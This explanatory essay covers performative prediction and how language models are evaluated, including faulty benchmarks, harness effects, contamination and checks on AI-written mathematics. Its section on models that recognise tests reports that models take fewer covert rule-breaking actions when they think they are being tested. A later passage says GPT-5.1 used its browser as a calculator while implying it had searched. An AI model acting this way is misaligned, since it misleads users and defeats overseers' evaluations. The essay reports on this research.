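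### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can change the outcome it is meant to predict, even when nobody is trying to fool the model. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this "performative prediction" and worked out when repeated retraining converges.

Suppose a festival would draw an average of 10,000 people if the published forecast were zero, and every two people in the forecast attract one more. In thousands, the average attendance is 10 + 0.5θ, where θ is the forecast. If the organiser starts with a forecast of 0 and then uses each year's attendance as the next year's forecast, the forecasts run 0, 10, 15, 17.5 and approach 20, where the forecast and the average attendance match. If each person in the forecast attracts 1.2 others instead of 0.5, the forecasts run 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing, at least until there are no more people to attract.

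In general, let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that results from deploying model θ. Each round of retraining picks the model with the lowest expected loss on the data that the last one produced:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] for z drawn from D(θ_t).

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model if

ε · β / γ < 1.

Here ε is how far the distribution can move for each unit of change in the model, β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the loss's smallest upward curvature around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the festival forecasts converge if the forecast's effect is between −1 and 1.

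A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model, which would produce different data, might have a lower error. Suppose that larger forecasts also make attendance less predictable, so that its variance equals θ. The expected squared error is then

(10 − 0.5θ)² + θ.

The average squared error is 20 at the stable forecast of 20 and reaches its minimum of 19 at a forecast of 18. But ordinary retraining moves the organiser away from this better forecast. After forecasting 18, the organiser sees an average attendance of 19 and raises the next forecast to 19, then to 19.5, and so on back towards 20.

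In some systems, retraining never settles on one model. Once all the lender's applicants wear Oxford shoes, for example, shoes no longer predict repayment, so a retrained model gives them no weight. If applicants then go back to the shoes they prefer, shoes predict repayment again, and the next model gives higher scores to applicants in Oxfords. The theorem doesn't apply here because a small change in the lender's rule can make every applicant change shoes.

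Even at a stable point, low error doesn't show what would have happened without the prediction. An organiser who forecasts 20,000 visitors and gets 20,000 looks well informed, but only 10,000 would have come if the forecast had been zero.

### Measuring the feedback

The strength of this feedback is hard to measure in the field because the prediction and the outcome usually have other causes in common. In a 2025 study, Perdomo and colleagues examined nearly a decade of data from Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts. The system ranked students' risk accurately. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

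If a dropout warning system helped schools keep students enrolled, its predictions would look less accurate. Suppose it gives 100 students a 40% risk of dropping out, and only 25 of them do. Either the system overestimated the risk or the schools' help kept about 15 students from leaving, and the outcomes alone don't show which. Retraining on these outcomes would also lower the predicted risk of similar students, who might then get less help.

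Daniel Björkegren and colleagues reported better evidence of strategic response in 2020, from a field experiment in Kenya. They paid participants according to rules based on their phone use. Rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change outperformed rules from ordinary training. The lender could likewise give less weight to shoes, which are easy to change, than to years of steady income.

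Randomly varying the predictions measures the feedback more directly. If organisers in similar towns publish forecasts of 15,000 or 25,000 at random, and average attendance is 5,000 higher with the larger forecast, then each extra person forecast raises attendance by 0.5 on average. Celestine Mendler-Dünner and colleagues applied this idea to online search in 2024, with a browser extension that randomly rearranged results and recorded how clicks changed. Their experiment measured how users respond to a ranking, but not how websites would rewrite their pages over the following months to rank higher.

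## Observations of language models in tests and in use

A malware classifier does one task, so its developers at least know what kind of case it will handle. People use a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, for tasks as different as fixing software, drafting contracts and planning holidays, and nobody knows in advance in what proportions. Developers mostly report the model's scores on fixed sets of benchmark tasks. These scores can mislead even about those tasks if the marking is faulty or the model has already seen the answers.

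### Faulty tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from bug reports in 12 open-source projects. A model receives the report and the code and writes a fix, which has to pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 after three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems for unclear instructions and unfair tests.

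Many flaws survived that review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 cases, the tests accept only one way of writing the fix. For example, one test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the bug report, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 26 cases, the tests check for requirements that aren't in the report.

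The 59.4% figure applies to problems that a model often failed, not to a random sample. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, but the audit left out 362 problems. Tests that reject correct fixes are probably rarer among those 362, because o3 passed them reliably. Some of their tests may accept wrong fixes, but an audit of failures can't find that flaw.

OpenAI also checked for contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test problems, so that the test data are no longer independent of the model. GPT-5 questioned one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem didn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled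 in its reasoning roughly which software release had introduced it.

Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so the two effects can cancel out. Suppose one model writes working fixes for 450 of the 500 problems, but the tests wrongly reject 60 of them. A second model writes working fixes for 400. The tests would wrongly reject 60 of those too, but the model has memorized what the tests require for 50 of the 60, so they reject only 10. Both models score 390 out of 500, or 78%. On equally hard problems that neither has seen, the first would fix 90% and the second at most 80%.

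### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and is scored on how many actions it needs compared with human players. The model plays through a harness, a program that passes it the game state and carries out its moves. In September 2026 the benchmark's organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

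| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. Both columns use the same puzzles and model, but the model receives different inputs when choosing a move. The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different effort levels. Changing the harness changes the score by about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort.

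People can easily mistake a difference between test harnesses for progress between models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI had already investigated Sol's low score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model's reasoning was retained and long conversations were condensed. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company has an interest in the higher number, but its argument is reasonable for people who use ChatGPT or its coding product, Codex, because both use these settings.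 A company that connects the model to its own software without them should expect something closer to the Standard result. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every developer's model alike.

Neither score predicts performance at an office job. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Benchmark tasks and paid work

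In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a more direct comparison between a benchmark and its real counterpart. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this inconsistency, METR divided the acceptance rate for AI fixes by 68%, so a rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%.

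After this adjustment, about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some broke other code or were poorly written, and some didn't solve the problem. These tests accept work that a maintainer would send back, which is the opposite of the flaw OpenAI's audit found. However, the fixes came from models of mid-2024 to late 2025, and the models, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after a review.

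METR had also run a randomised experiment on work outside any benchmark. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, although they believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. By February 2026 METR thought that newer tools were probably speeding programmers up, but it no longer trusted the experiment's design. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks where they most wanted its help, so the experiment was probably missing the tasks where AI helps most.

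The choice of tasks matters just as much outside programming. For GDPval, published in September 2025, OpenAI had professionals in 44 occupations write tasks based on their own work. Other professionals compared models' work with human experts' work without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half the comparisons. A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them.

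The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the model delivers one piece of work. The freelance projects were longer, often involved design, video or 3D models, and counted as successes only if a reasonable client would have accepted the whole result. Both figures are a year old and are weak evidence about current models. But someone who had seen only one benchmark would have badly misjudged how models of that time would do on the other. One of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions for drawing wider conclusions from a score is that results agree across relevant versions of a task, and the results for these two versions of "paid work" did not agree.

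### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were tests. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing.

Some models' outputs include unprompted remarks about being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They also presented causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their reasoning describes the situation as a test.

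If recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, a test can underestimate how often the model misbehaves in use. Suppose the model breaks a rule in 1% of the cases it believes are tests and 5% of those it believes are real. If it believes 80% of test cases are tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. If it believes only 10% of real cases are tests, the rate in use is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%. The mix of cases has changed, as with the day and night photographs, but here the developer can't directly observe which cases the model believes are tests.

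The model's remarks are a poor substitute for that information, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility and then ignore it. Part of the rise from 2% to 20.6% could therefore reflect a change in what the model writes rather than in what it can detect. The experiments support the claim that awareness can affect behaviour, but because they took place entirely in tests, they don't establish how often models misbehave in ordinary use, or that they behave worse there.

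One way to reduce the problem is to build tests from real conversations. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described a method that uses past conversations from users who allow this, with identifying details removed. They delete the old model's last reply, have a new model write its own, and check the new replies for known kinds of misconduct. Because the prompts come from real users, they look like ordinary use and appear in roughly the same proportions. The researchers found that such a test could have revealed, before GPT-5.1's release, that the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for information.

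These conversations were recorded with the old model, so they contain its earlier replies. People may bring different tasks to a better model, much as loan applicants respond to a new lending rule. Most replies have no answer key, so another model usually has to judge them, and its mistakes affect the estimate. For a model that edits files or buys things online, testers also have to recreate the files and websites, and the model could detect the test if the copies are poor.

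### Mathematics that few people can check

A language model's answer to an open research question can't be checked against a known answer. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of related results. It had released ten such results together in August. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

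A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised 14 more, some to repair proofs.

Experts have yet to check most of the manuscripts, so three withdrawals out of 722 is not an error rate. The results with Lean proofs are also a poor guide to the rest, because a false result can't get a valid Lean proof. If 90 of 100 results are correct and half of the correct ones have Lean proofs, the remaining 55 results include all 10 false ones. Then 18% of the results without Lean proofs are false, compared with 10% overall.

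Experts could estimate this percentage by checking a random sample of the unverified results. So far they have mostly looked at papers in their own fields. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts and found seven relevant. Only one of the seven had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He wants OpenAI to publish the list of problems that the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. That list would help mathematicians judge where the model is reliable.

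Expert judgement is slow and sometimes unavailable. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who couldn't understand a manuscript on one of his favourite problems. OpenAI had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

### What a formal proof certifies

A Lean proof is the strongest available substitute for an answer key. It checks the individual result, so users don't have to assume that the new problem resembles earlier ones. But it proves only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one in the manuscript.

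Even when the statements match, the arguments may not. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked the model to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0 the false factorisation gives −1, while p(0) is 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and the Lean proof is sound, but the argument that the user wanted to check is wrong.

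Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations of fluid motion, and released a written paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper controls the size of a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean proof doesn't verify the written one, but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs.

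How much this matters depends on whether the reader wants to trust the result or the written argument. To trust the result, a mathematician has to compare the theorem's statement and definitions in Lean with the original question, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. Other mathematicians would learn from and build on the written argument, so someone has to compare it with the code step by step or check it without the code. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Like the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation, this limits what works in general, but experts can still check a particular paper.

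Outsiders can't yet use either kind of check on one of OpenAI's later claims. On 26 October the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on a sound mathematical basis. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee says it wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

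### Answers that contradict each other

Most questions that people ask a language model have no formal version that a computer could check. An easier test is to ask related questions and see whether the answers are consistent. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass by June and, asked separately, a 45% chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100%, so at least one must be wrong, and this is clear before June. Subtracting 7.5 percentage points from each would reduce the sum of the squared errors in either case, from 0.293 to 0.281 if the bill passes and from 0.793 to 0.781 if it doesn't.

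Passing such a test is much weaker evidence. A model that answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself in this way, and neither does one that reasons carefully from a false premise. Agreement among several solutions is also weak evidence, whether they come from the same model or from different models. In the withdrawn mathematics manuscripts, two papers used a construction that depended on the sign error in the third, so agreement among the three would not have been evidence that they were right.

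Consistency may still help in choosing between models. In 2024 Daniel Paleka and colleagues generated sets of logically related forecasting questions and measured how badly various language-model forecasters contradicted themselves. The more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, though the researchers could check this only on questions whose answers were known. Using consistency to choose a forecaster for the next century assumes that the same relation holds for questions that can't yet be scored. A model trained to avoid contradictions could also become more consistent without becoming more accurate.
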